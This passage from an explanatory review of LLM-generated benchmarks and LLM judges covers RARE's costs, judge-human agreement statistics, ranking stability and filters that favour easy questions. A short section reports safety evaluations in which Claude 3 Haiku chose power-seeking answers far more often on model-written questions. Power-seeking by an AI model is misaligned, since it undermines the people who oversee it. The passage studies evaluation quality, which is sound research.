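Each finished question cost 27 cents on average, but would have cost 14 cents if every group had produced one. Yield also explains most of the difference in cost per question between the specialised collections. The patent and legal collections cost almost the same to build ($169.63 and $170.66), but the patent collection yielded 480 questions and the legal one 605.

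Checking for repeated facts cost about $31 to $32 for each specialised collection but $2.69 for Wikipedia, where few facts recur. Benchmark builders working with varied documents can therefore expect to pay less for that stage.

Most of the possible savings are in the last stage. A pipeline could run the strictest check first and stop as soon as a candidate fails. For four-hop patent questions, starting with answer exclusion would remove almost half the candidates before the other four checks. The pass rates for the later checks would then describe only the remaining candidates, so a builder who wants to compare the checks would need to run all five on at least a sample.

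The pipeline would save more by writing three candidates at first, and more only if all three fail. If 45% of candidates pass and their results are independent, three candidates give an 83% chance of at least one survivor. If further candidates from the same facts rarely pass either, the builder can skip them and move on to another group. However, starting with fewer candidates leaves the ranking fewer questions to choose from, and when only one survives, the four qualities have no effect on the choice.

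## Agreement between automatic checks and people

An LLM judge's approval is useful only if people would usually approve the same question. To test this for RARE, Cho and Lee had eight researchers in natural language processing review 480 decisions by their judge, GPT-5 Nano. The decisions covered 240 atomic facts and 240 candidate questions, and the judge had passed half of each and failed the other half. The items came evenly from the finance, patent and legal collections and from questions with one to four hops, but none came from Wikipedia.

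The researchers followed the same written criteria as the judge and settled about 17 items through group discussion. Cho and Lee then treated the researchers' verdicts as correct.

### What the researchers found

The results for questions were:

| | People found a fault | People found no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected the question | 61 | 59 | 120 |
| Judge accepted the question | 12 | 108 | 120 |

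Cho and Lee count "fail" as the positive result, so a true positive is a faulty question that the judge rejected. Precision is the share of rejections that people agreed with, and recall is the share of faulty questions that the judge caught:

precision = 61 ÷ (61 + 59) = 50.8%

recall = 61 ÷ (61 + 12) = 83.6%

Someone who uses the finished benchmark never sees the rejected questions. What matters to that person is how many of the accepted ones are faulty:

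faulty share of accepted questions = 12 ÷ (12 + 108) = 10%

Cho and Lee highlight a lower figure, 4.2%. They add the 12 faulty questions and 8 faulty facts that the judge missed, and divide the total by all 480 items. But the judge rejected 240 of those items, so they can't contain a missed fault. Leaving them out doubles the figure to 8.3%, and counting only the accepted questions raises it to 10%.

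The judge did somewhat better on facts than on questions:

| Measure | Questions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that people agreed with (precision) | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| Faulty items that the judge caught (recall) | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| All decisions that people agreed with (accuracy) | 70.4% | 75.4% |
| Accepted items that were faulty | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Sound items that the judge rejected | 35.3% | 31.3% |

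The filter's accuracy on questions is less impressive than it looks, because accepting all 240 unread would have matched people's verdicts on 167 of them (69.6%). Although its accuracy barely reflects it, the filter does improve the benchmark by reducing the share of faulty questions among those accepted from 30% to 10%.

Recall depends on the sample's mix of accepted and rejected questions. Cho and Lee sampled equal numbers of each, so the 83.6% recall applies to a judge that accepts about half of all questions, as RARE's roughly does. A more lenient judge that accepted 80% of questions would catch only 56% of the faulty ones, if the same shares of its accepted and rejected questions were faulty. The 10% figure doesn't depend on this mix because it describes only accepted questions.

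The estimated share of faulty questions is still rough, because with 120 questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. If the ranking step neither favours nor avoids faulty questions, perhaps 100 to 290 of the 1,730 finished questions in RARE's three specialised collections are faulty. The researchers reviewed only the pass-or-fail decisions, so their verdicts don't show whether people agree with the judge's rankings for fluency, essentiality or validity.

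### The case for rejecting too much

Cho and Lee defend the low precision by arguing for zero tolerance. The low cost of their method supports this argument, since at about 27 cents per finished question, a benchmark builder can afford to lose a third of the sound ones.

A high rejection rate is useful only to the extent that it removes faulty questions. RARE's filter rejected many questions, but about half of them had no fault, and one in ten of the questions it accepted was faulty. A more accurate judge could reject fewer questions and also miss fewer faults.

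The mistaken rejections may also follow a pattern. Cho and Lee don't report which checks caused them, but the question clarity and answerability checks reject so few candidates that most of the 59 probably came from the other three. If the judge tends to reject one kind of sound question, that kind will stay underrepresented even if the same pipeline writes more questions.

If the model writing the questions improved, a larger share of the filter's rejections would be mistakes. People found faults in 30% of the sampled questions. Suppose a newer model wrote faulty questions only 10% of the time, while the judge still caught 83.6% of faulty questions and wrongly rejected 35.3% of sound ones. The accepted questions would be cleaner, with fewer than 3% faulty, but almost four in five rejections would be mistakes. A builder who changes the writing model should therefore measure the filter's errors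 again.

The builder could also have reviewers check more accepted questions and fewer rejected ones. Half of the items in RARE's check were ones the judge had rejected. Reviewing those shows how often the filter discards good questions, but measuring the benchmark's quality requires reviewing accepted ones. Estimating a 10% fault rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 accepted questions. RARE's researchers reviewed more items than that in total, but only 120 were accepted questions.

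### How far people agree with each other

Eight researchers judged 60 items each, for a total of 480 judgments, so each item apparently had one reviewer, apart from the items they discussed. YourBench, by comparison, collected three ratings per question. Cho and Lee don't report how often two researchers would have agreed, which makes the 10% harder to interpret.

If the researchers caught every faulty question but also wrongly objected to 5% of sound ones, the true share of faulty questions would be about 5%. If they never objected wrongly but missed a quarter of the faulty questions, the true share would be about 13%.

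QGEval shows how much careful reviewers can differ. Its three annotators were postgraduate students working on question generation and question answering, who had written guidelines and had practised on 100 samples. Fu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same question. *D*ₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the same scores were shuffled at random among the questions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

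| Dimension | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | 0.559 | 0.800 |
| Conciseness | 0.515 | 0.755 |
| Answerability | 0.354 | 0.661 |
| Clarity | 0.375 | 0.576 |
| Consistency with the passage | 0.181 | 0.445 |
| Relevance | 0.233 | 0.437 |
| Fluency | 0.226 | 0.427 |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Before the review, none of the seven dimensions reached 0.667. Afterwards, answer consistency reached 0.8, conciseness was between the two thresholds, and answerability was just below 0.667.

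The students could have agreed on most questions and still had a low alpha. Suppose two annotators score 100 questions, each giving 2 points to four of them and 3 points to the rest, but only one question gets a 2 from both. They agree on 94 questions and disagree on 6. Two scores drawn at random from their 200 would differ only 7.7% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.077, or about 0.22. That is close to the students' first result for fluency, where most scores were also 3. The students probably gave the same score to most questions but often disagreed about which few were worse.

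A filter is meant to find the few questions that fail the quality criteria. If people can't agree on which questions fail, an automatic judge that disagrees with one person may be no worse than a second person.

Agreement rose in the second round partly because of how the round was designed. Students rechecked identical questions that had received different scores. A student whose score was two points away from the other two students' scores reviewed it, and all three discussed any question that had received a 1, a 2 and a 3. This process corrects careless mistakes, but it also encourages a student with an unusual opinion to adopt the majority's. The earlier figures are therefore a better guide to how reliable a single reviewer's score is, since the later ones measure agreement after consultation.

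Human ratings are therefore a more reliable standard for some criteria than for others. Whether the given answer fits the question is fairly clear-cut, so a benchmark builder can expect an automatic judge to match people on it. For fluency, the builder would do better to collect several ratings per question and compare the judge with their average. Reporting how well one person's ratings predict another's would also give readers a realistic target for the judge.

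### How far models agree with each other

Some benchmark builders check a judge against other models instead of people. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions about microscope images. A Gemini model had written the questions from research papers, and four models from different developers scored the same 200 questions from 1 to 5.

| Dimension | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Max |
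|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.86 | 4.90 |
| Question clarity | 3.64 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.35 |
| Option quality | 3.80 | 4.18 | 4.66 | 4.77 |
| Answer correctness | 4.03 | 4.12 | 4.72 | 4.81 |
| Overall quality | 3.84 | 4.05 | 4.18 | 4.74 |
| Average | 3.86 | 4.10 | 4.47 | 4.71 |

Xiao and colleagues report an average of 4.08 across the models (the mean of the four averages in the table is 4.29) and call this strong evidence of near-expert quality. But the averages differ by up to 0.85 points, so the benchmark's apparent quality depends heavily on which model judges it. If a builder required an average of at least 4, the benchmark would fail with GPT-5.5 as the judge and pass with any of the other three.

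The models agree better on relative quality. All four gave clarity their lowest score, which is more useful than any of the averages because it doesn't depend on how high each model tends to score. However, the averages don't show whether the models gave low scores to the same questions. Claude and Gemini gave almost identical scores for clarity, but their low scores could be for entirely different questions. Without human ratings, it is also impossible to tell whether GPT-5.5's scores were too low or Qwen's too high.

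Models can agree much more closely on a yes-or-no decision. *MKG-RAG-BENCH* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Antigua and Barbuda – member of – United Nations". GPT-5 first removed facts that wouldn't lead to useful questions. For example, "Sun – is a – star" might lead to "What is the Sun?", which most models can answer without searching.

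Two other models repeated the filtering on 300 samples, half of them involving images. Qwen3.5 matched the GPT-based decisions 99.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.0%. People agreed with the decisions only 88% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that the prompt is narrow. The model is instructed to reject facts only when they lead mostly to administrative concepts or placeholders such as "thing" or "location", or when the relationship is too vague. Different models can apply this rule consistently, while people may have a broader idea of what makes a useful question. The paper doesn't give the annotators' instructions, so it is unclear whether they applied the same rule.

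The paper also doesn't report how many people took part or how often they chose to keep a fact, which affects how impressive 88% is. About three-quarters of the facts in the general-knowledge graph ended up in the benchmark. If people and GPT-5 each kept three-quarters of the facts at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this case kappa would be (0.88 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or 0.68, which is good agreement but far from enough to treat the automatic check and human judgment as interchangeable.

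Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model introduces little bias into the filter. Their results support this but don't show that the decisions the models agree on are right. A majority vote among the three models would hardly help, because it could overturn GPT-5 only where both of the others disagreed with it, and Qwen3.5 disagreed on just one of the 300 samples.

How much a second judge would help RARE depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first, GPT-5 Nano. If the second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, the share of accepted questions that are faulty would fall from 10% to about 3%. If it missed the same faults, the share would stay near 10%. A builder should therefore choose a second judge that catches faults people found and the first judge missed, rather than one that agrees closely with the first.

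The knowledge-graph paper also tests its filter by examining the facts it rejects. With search results, GPT-5 gave exactly the right answer to 18.5% of image questions based on facts the filter kept, but only 8.0% of those based on facts it rejected. The paper presents this as evidence that rejected facts lead to unclear questions. However, the same gap would appear if the filter were removing clear but hard questions, so someone still needs to read a sample of the questions.

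### Which faults judges handle worst

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with people in the most detail, using multiple-choice questions. It tested 23 models on two kinds of fault that a judge can find by reading. The first is a shortcut that lets a model pick the right option without knowing the question. The second is breaking any of 19 writing rules used in education, such as avoiding vague terms and having only one best answer.

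The table shows kappa, measured against human labels, for five of the models. The last column covers questions from human-written student exams.

| Judge | Shortcuts | Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Writing errors in student exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Command R | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
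| GPT-5 Nano | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Most of these judges were worse at detecting writing errors than shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano, the judge that RARE uses, was much worse than GPT-5 at both. On writing errors in AI benchmarks, GPT-5 Nano agreed with people 74% of the time, the same as a judge that never reports an error would.

RARE's own human check gives a kappa of 0.41 for questions and 0.51 for facts. These figures aren't directly comparable because the faults and samples differ. Still, both sets of results suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a mediocre judge and that RARE would probably benefit from a stronger one, though it would cost more.

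On some tasks, the best automatic judges agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Two people who labelled the same 50 items for shortcuts agreed on 84%, and GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 82%. For each writing rule, two people agreed on at least 85% of items. Balepur and colleagues used graduate researchers for this labelling because earlier research had found that crowd workers disagreed with experts 25% of the time.

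When faults are rare, a judge can score high accuracy without finding any. In the student exams, only about 7% of the labels marked an error, so a judge that reports none is right 93% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, also scored 93%, but its kappa was 0.02, so it was almost useless for finding errors. A benchmark builder who reports only a judge's accuracy could easily miss this.

No single model was best at checking every writing rule. For example, GPT-5 was best at finding unclear language and unnecessary information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at finding vague terms and questions with more than one correct answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore use a different judge for each rule where it helps. Choosing the best of 23 models on one set of labels makes the winner look slightly better than it is, so anyone who copies this approach should test the chosen judges on new labels.

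RARE uses the same judge for all five checks. Nearly every question passes the clarity check, yet some of the questions about company audits are unclear, which suggests that some of the faults the judge misses concern clarity. To confirm this, people would have to label questions separately for each check, as Balepur and colleagues did for each writing rule.

### Judges and their own model family

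A judge model might also favour questions written by a model from its own family, because similar training makes it likely to accept the same wording. RARE runs this risk because GPT-5 writes the questions and GPT-5 Nano judges them. The risk is greater in STELLA, where each model reviews its own drafts. RARE's human check counts the faults the judge missed, but it can't show how many were missed because of this bias.

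The results from *SPM-Bench* also don't establish whether models favour questions written by their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave high scores to questions written by another Gemini model, but Qwen gave higher ones. Xiao and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but that doesn't explain why Qwen would favour Gemini's questions. Qwen may just give higher scores in general. The close agreement in the knowledge-graph benchmark isn't evidence against family bias, because the models judged facts from existing databases, not text that one of them had written.

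Testing whether a judge model favours its own family requires questions from at least two model families and human ratings of all of them. Suppose people give GPT's questions an average of 4.0 and Claude's 4.2, while a GPT judge gives them 4.6 and 4.3. The judge rates GPT's questions 0.6 points higher than people do, but Claude's only 0.1 points higher. This difference of 0.5 points suggests a bias towards its own family. The judge's scores alone would show a difference of only 0.3 points.

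## Whether accepted questions make a good benchmark

A benchmark can rank systems badly even if every question in it is sound. Filters check one question at a time, but difficulty, variety and the ranking of systems depend on the whole set.

Even if every question in a benchmark passes every check, the mix of question types can determine which system scores higher. Suppose system A correctly answers 90% of questions about dates and 60% of questions that ask for explanations, while system B answers 70% and 85%. On a benchmark with 70 date questions and 30 explanation questions, A scores 81 and B scores 74.5. With the proportions reversed, A scores 69 and B scores 80.5. Difficulty matters too, because if all systems answer the same 95 of 100 questions correctly, their scores can differ only on the other five.

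A builder therefore also needs to know whether generated questions rank systems in the same order as questions written by people.

### Two reading tests rewritten by a model

Gill and colleagues recreated CondaQA, which tests whether models understand negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Both use Wikipedia passages and include small edits that test whether a model followed the text. In one CondaQA passage, Parsons loses nearly all his possessions in a fire, except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, he loses the guitar too, which changes the answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version correctly.

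GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. After each major change to the prompt, one of the researchers judged 16 questions against the original guidelines.

| Round | Change for CondaQA | Sound | Change for DROP | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the instructions given to human writers | 18.7% | Use the instructions given to human writers | 62.5% |
| 2 | Use only the part about questions | 25.0% | Write a new prompt | 25.0% |
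| 3 | Write a new prompt | 37.5% | Generate eight questions and filter out simple ones | 31.3% |
| 4 | Generate eight questions and filter them | 68.7% | Filter out double questions and wrong answer types | 43.8% |
| 5 | Filter out questions that restate the negation | 81.2% | Ask for particular types of reasoning | 75.0% |
| 6 | Add examples of types of reasoning | 37.5% | Filter out questions that need outside knowledge | 100% |
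| Larger sample | Round 5 prompt, 114 questions | 72.8% | Round 6 prompt, 115 questions | 88.7% |

Adding types of reasoning to the prompt helped with DROP but more than halved the rate for CondaQA, so a prompt that works for one benchmark may not work for another.

Both rates fell in the larger samples, as expected after picking the best of several prompts using only 16 questions each. A prompt that produces 88.7% sound questions still has a 15% chance of scoring 16 out of 16. The rate for edits that add a step of reasoning to a DROP question fell further, from 81.2% to 65.0%. Builders should measure the final prompt on a fresh sample of at least 100 questions.

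### What researchers preferred

Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and human-written material, shown in random order. Gill and colleagues conclude that these judges generally preferred the generated edits, but the margins were small. The judges preferred the model's CondaQA questions in 11 of 31 comparisons and the human writer's in 10. For DROP questions, they preferred the model's in 8 of 32 comparisons and the human writer's in 6, and the rest were ties. They preferred the human-written versions of DROP's added reasoning steps, by 11 to 6.

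The model's lead looks larger in a second analysis, limited to comparisons where both the researcher and one of the paper's authors judged the generated version sound. In that analysis, the model won 53.3% of the CondaQA question comparisons and lost 20.0%. But the analysis favours the model because it leaves out the model's faulty questions and keeps the faulty human-written ones. The safer conclusion is that researchers did not notice anything worse about the generated material.

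### Easier questions and a different order

Gill and colleagues paid 59 people to answer the generated questions and, to obtain reliable answers, kept only the questions on which at least two of three people agreed. They then ran seven models on both versions of each test. The CondaQA columns below show how often a model answered a question correctly for all four versions of its passage. The DROP columns show F1, the word overlap with the reference answer.

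| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 39.5% | 71.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 40.9% | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.9% | 44.1% | 73.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9% | 44.5% | 57.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.5% | 44.5% | 61.7% | 83.0% |
| o3-mini | 40.5% | 47.3% | 75.2% | 92.7% |
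| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 50.9% | 62.8% | 83.9% |

Every model scored 17 to 22 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written sample. However, that sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8% on it but 83.1% on 1,000 questions drawn from the full DROP test set, which is close to its score on the generated questions. The generated set is therefore easier than this sample but not clearly easier than DROP as a whole.

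On CondaQA, the order of the models almost reversed. Spearman's ρ between the two columns, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.97. On DROP, ρ is 0.96 because only Claude and Gemini changed places.

The reversal on CondaQA is weaker evidence than it looks. The generated version had only 44 complete groups of questions, so the 11-point gap between first and last place is a difference of five groups. Running each model five times shows how much its answers vary, but not how much a different set of questions would change the ranking. OpenAI's models also did relatively well on the generated questions, which an OpenAI model wrote, but took the bottom three places on the original ones. Models could have an advantage on questions written by a model from the same family, though the DROP results show no sign of this.

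### Soundness and variety in YourBench

*YourBench* reports a more favourable result. Human raters, by majority vote, judged about 85% of questions sound, averaged over the 26 models that wrote the questions. The reported agreement of 0.71 uses Gwet's AC1, which can stay high when most ratings are the same. If 80% to 85% of the individual ratings were "valid", Krippendorff's alpha for the same data would be only about 0.15 to 0.4. The average is probably a fair estimate, but a single annotator's verdict on one question is not very reliable.

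The models that wrote the soundest questions did not always write the most varied ones.

| Writing model | Sound questions | Variety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 0.93 |

The variety score combines the average difference in meaning between questions with how evenly they spread across clusters of similar questions. The second part uses entropy:

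*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of questions in cluster *k*. If 100 questions are spread evenly over four clusters, *H* is 2. If 97 are in one cluster and the other three clusters have one each, *H* is about 0.24.

A builder who chose a question-writing model by soundness alone would pick o3-mini, whose questions were the least varied. DeepSeek V3's results show that this trade-off between soundness and variety is avoidable. However, irrelevant questions can raise the variety score as easily as good ones.

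*YourBench* also removes near-duplicates from the finished set. It keeps one question from each cluster of very similar ones and weights it by the cluster's size. This saves computation, but a topic overused by the models that wrote the questions still counts for more in the final score.

### The imitation of MMLU

To test rankings, *YourBench* generated multiple-choice questions on seven MMLU subjects, using a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Eight models answered both the original and the generated questions. The averages below weight subjects equally.

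| Model | Original | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, as the paper reports. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly from these and would put Qwen2.5 7B second on the generated questions. The match is partly luck, because the models in second to fourth place are about half a point apart on the generated questions, and each average has a standard error of about one point. On the original questions, the same three models are almost six points apart.

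The paper also reports a much lower correlation, 0.30, when it compares all 56 scores instead of the eight averages. This figure understates how stable the rankings are, because it mixes differences between models with differences between subjects. Social science was the easiest subject in the original and the hardest in the imitation, which lowers the correlation even if the models keep the same order. Within each subject, the rank correlation is between 0.81 and 0.98.

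The change in difficulty is more worrying. *YourBench* describes its questions as consistently harder, but seven of the eight models scored higher on the generated virology and anatomy questions than on the originals. In social science, seven models scored 46–52% on the generated questions, down from 80–92% on the originals. The strongest models usually pull ahead on hard questions, so such a narrow range could also mean that many reference answers are wrong or that many questions make no sense without the Wikipedia page. The human ratings can't settle this because they covered questions from a different document collection.

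### Why one ranking held and the other changed

The two studies differ most in how far apart the models' scores were. The eight models in *YourBench* ranged from 50% to 85% on the original questions, and even a rough test can rank models spread that widely. On the original CondaQA groups, four of the seven models scored within 1.4 points of each other, so even a second set of human-written questions would probably have ranked those four differently.

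Test size also matters. The MMLU imitation had about 5,600 questions, judging by its standard errors, and averaging over seven subjects cancelled out some of each one's oddities. CondaQA's consistency measure is also strict, since one badly edited passage can make a model fail the whole group.

The tasks also differ in that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a model can turn into questions fairly easily, while CondaQA tests what follows from a negated statement. The generated CondaQA questions were simpler in form, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human-written ones.

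DROP helps separate these explanations. It had only 66 generated questions and also tests reasoning, but the models compared on it were further apart, and their order held. Together, the studies support using generated questions to tell strong models from weak ones, but give little support for using them to choose between models of similar ability, which is the choice developers usually face.

### Ranking search settings and answering models

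A RAG benchmark has to compare two components, the search and the model that writes the answer. Van Elburg and colleagues used the human and generated questions from their four document collections to test each separately. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For the search, they compared four settings: returning one chunk, up to five, up to ten, and ten regardless of how poorly the chunks matched the question. Four settings form six pairs, so one reversed pair gives a τ of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Across the collections, τ averaged 0.84 when they scored answers by BLEU and 0.67 when they used two other measures of similarity to the reference answer.

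This is encouraging, but the settings were easy to rank because returning more chunks usually gave better answers. The generated questions also hid a problem with the one-chunk setting, because the top chunk was often enough to answer them but often not enough to answer human-written questions. The average τ was only 0.08 on a measure of how well the search ranked relevant chunks.

The generated questions about a Warsaw university faculty, by contrast, favoured the wrong search system, partly because their length helped one kind of search more than another. Van Elburg and colleagues changed only the settings of one system, so the questions' wording probably affected all four versions similarly.

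Rankings of answering models were much less reliable. The researchers compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, and several values of τ were close to zero or negative. GPT-4o had written the questions and reference answers, which may have favoured answers in its own style. That can't fully explain the result, because the rankings also differed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

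The human benchmark for the two company collections may also favour a particular style, because an expert made its reference answers by editing those of an existing chatbot. With at most five systems in each comparison, the researchers did not test for statistical significance. They deliberately left the generated questions unfiltered, so it is unknown whether a filter like RARE's would have improved the rankings.

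### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how much a single question contributes to a ranking. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with four properties for each question:

*P*(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The lower limit on that chance, *c*, allows for guessing, and the upper limit, *d*, applies even to a very strong model. The table shows three invented questions with *c* = 0 and *d* = 1.

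| Question | *a* | *b* | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for ranking | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Too easy | 2 | −3 | 98% | almost 100% |
| Barely related to ability | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% |

All three questions could be sound, but only the first separates these two models well. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They first removed the 8% of questions on which every generative model chose the same answer, since those can't help rank the models. Most of these were questions every model got right.

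Balepur and colleagues used the same theory to study flaws in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Questions that also appeared online were easier and discriminated less, as expected if models had memorized them. Questions with shortcuts or writing errors were harder but discriminated more.

That second result seems odd, since a badly written question ought to add noise. It may be because stronger models are better at guessing what the writer meant. Such a question separates strong models from weak ones, but partly by an ability the benchmark isn't supposed to test. High discrimination is therefore not enough to establish measurement validity.

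Writing errors also affected scores and rankings. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more writing errors, compared with 84% of the others. When Balepur and colleagues removed these error-prone questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the old one, compared with 0.99 after removing the same number of questions at random. Removing the questions that appeared online, or those with shortcuts, did not change the order.

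Flaws can also make a benchmark look usefully difficult. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with extra wrong options written by models, and average accuracy on it was 63%, against 79% on the original. But the judges in Balepur and colleagues' study found more than one correct option in 22% of its questions, compared with 10% in the original. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the listed answer is "zero". A model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a tested model that picks it is marked wrong for a correct answer.

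### Models as benchmark designers

Zheng and colleagues score models on the benchmarks the models write. Six models wrote questions on computer science, medicine, mathematics and the understanding of other people's beliefs. Each received a summary of the subject and quotas for topics, formats and difficulty. At least ten models then answered the questions, and the pipeline removed faulty questions.

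Discrimination here is the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well on the rest of the set.

| Writing model | Faulty questions | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

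The two columns have a correlation of −0.62, from which Zheng and colleagues conclude that questions must be valid before they can be diagnostic. The evidence is weak because it comes from only six models, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation shrinks to about −0.15. The correlation also doesn't contradict the finding that badly written questions discriminate more, because the pipeline removed the questions it flagged as faulty before measuring discrimination.

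A model's skill at answering questions was only moderately correlated with its skill at writing them (ρ of about 0.37, again from a handful of models). The best question writer also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next ranked last overall but first in Chinese computer science, where its questions had an average discrimination of 0.434. A benchmark builder should therefore compare how well models write questions on the benchmark's subject, rather than choose the one that tops a general leaderboard.

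Most, but not all, model families did slightly better on questions from their own family. In English computer science, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions written by GPT, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on questions written by Claude. Claude may have written harder questions, so such gaps are not necessarily due to bias.

Two people also checked 146 of the questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). Their ratings of ambiguity had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.88, so they disagreed far more than chance would predict. The check suggests that gross errors are rare, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the wording is unclear.

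### An earlier warning from safety tests

Safety researchers saw early on that model-written questions can be rated higher than human-written ones and still produce very different results. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on tendencies such as seeking power, roughly two-thirds of them written by models. An audit in 2024 found that Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on that topic and 88% of the model-written ones. Across the whole dataset, an LLM judge gave the model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 for quality and the human-written ones 7.2.

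Questions written by newer models narrowed the average gap to 2 or 3 points, but only when the prompts listed topics taken from the human-written questions. Part of the original gap therefore came from the questions' topics. The audit also found mistakes in the human-written questions, so the lower figure for Haiku is not necessarily the right one.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond safety tests and the models of 2022. Gill and colleagues used a much stronger model to write questions, and their researchers found these no worse than the originals, but scores on the two sets still differed.

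### Whether filters favour easy questions

A filter could make a benchmark easier by rejecting hard questions more often than easy ones. Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest figures on this. The models that wrote the questions labelled each one with an intended difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Intended difficulty | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 2,174 | 95.7% |
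| 2 | 4,072 | 3,819 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 4,784 | 89.4% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 2,872 | 84.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 1,244 | 80.1% |

Hard questions may be faulty more often, since they give the writing model more chances to make a mistake. But the filter may also reject hard questions that have no fault. Its judge sees a sample of models' answers when it decides whether the reference answer is wrong, so a correct answer that most models miss can look like an error. Filtering had a small effect on the whole set, reducing the two hardest levels from 30% to 28% of the questions.

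The filter also favoured simple formats. It kept 94% of multiple-choice questions with one correct option but only 76% of those that required a structured answer, such as a list or table.

Some filters select easy questions by design. Van Elburg and colleagues describe ARES, an evaluation system for RAG that keeps a generated question only if a search based on meaning retrieves the passage it came from. This removes vague questions, but it also removes clear questions whose passages are hard to find, which are the ones a search benchmark needs most. In MKG-RAG-BENCH, too, GPT-5 did better on image questions based on facts the filter kept than on those based on rejected facts.

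But filtering can't be the only reason generated questions are easy. The questions in van Elburg and colleagues' study were unfiltered, and systems still scored higher on them than on human-written ones. Questions written with the passage at hand probably make that passage easy to find, even before filtering.

Gill and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step prompts and checks may have made the questions sounder but easier, though they didn't measure how hard the rejected questions were. Keeping only questions on which two of three people agreed may have had the same effect, since people disagree about hard questions as well as unsound ones.

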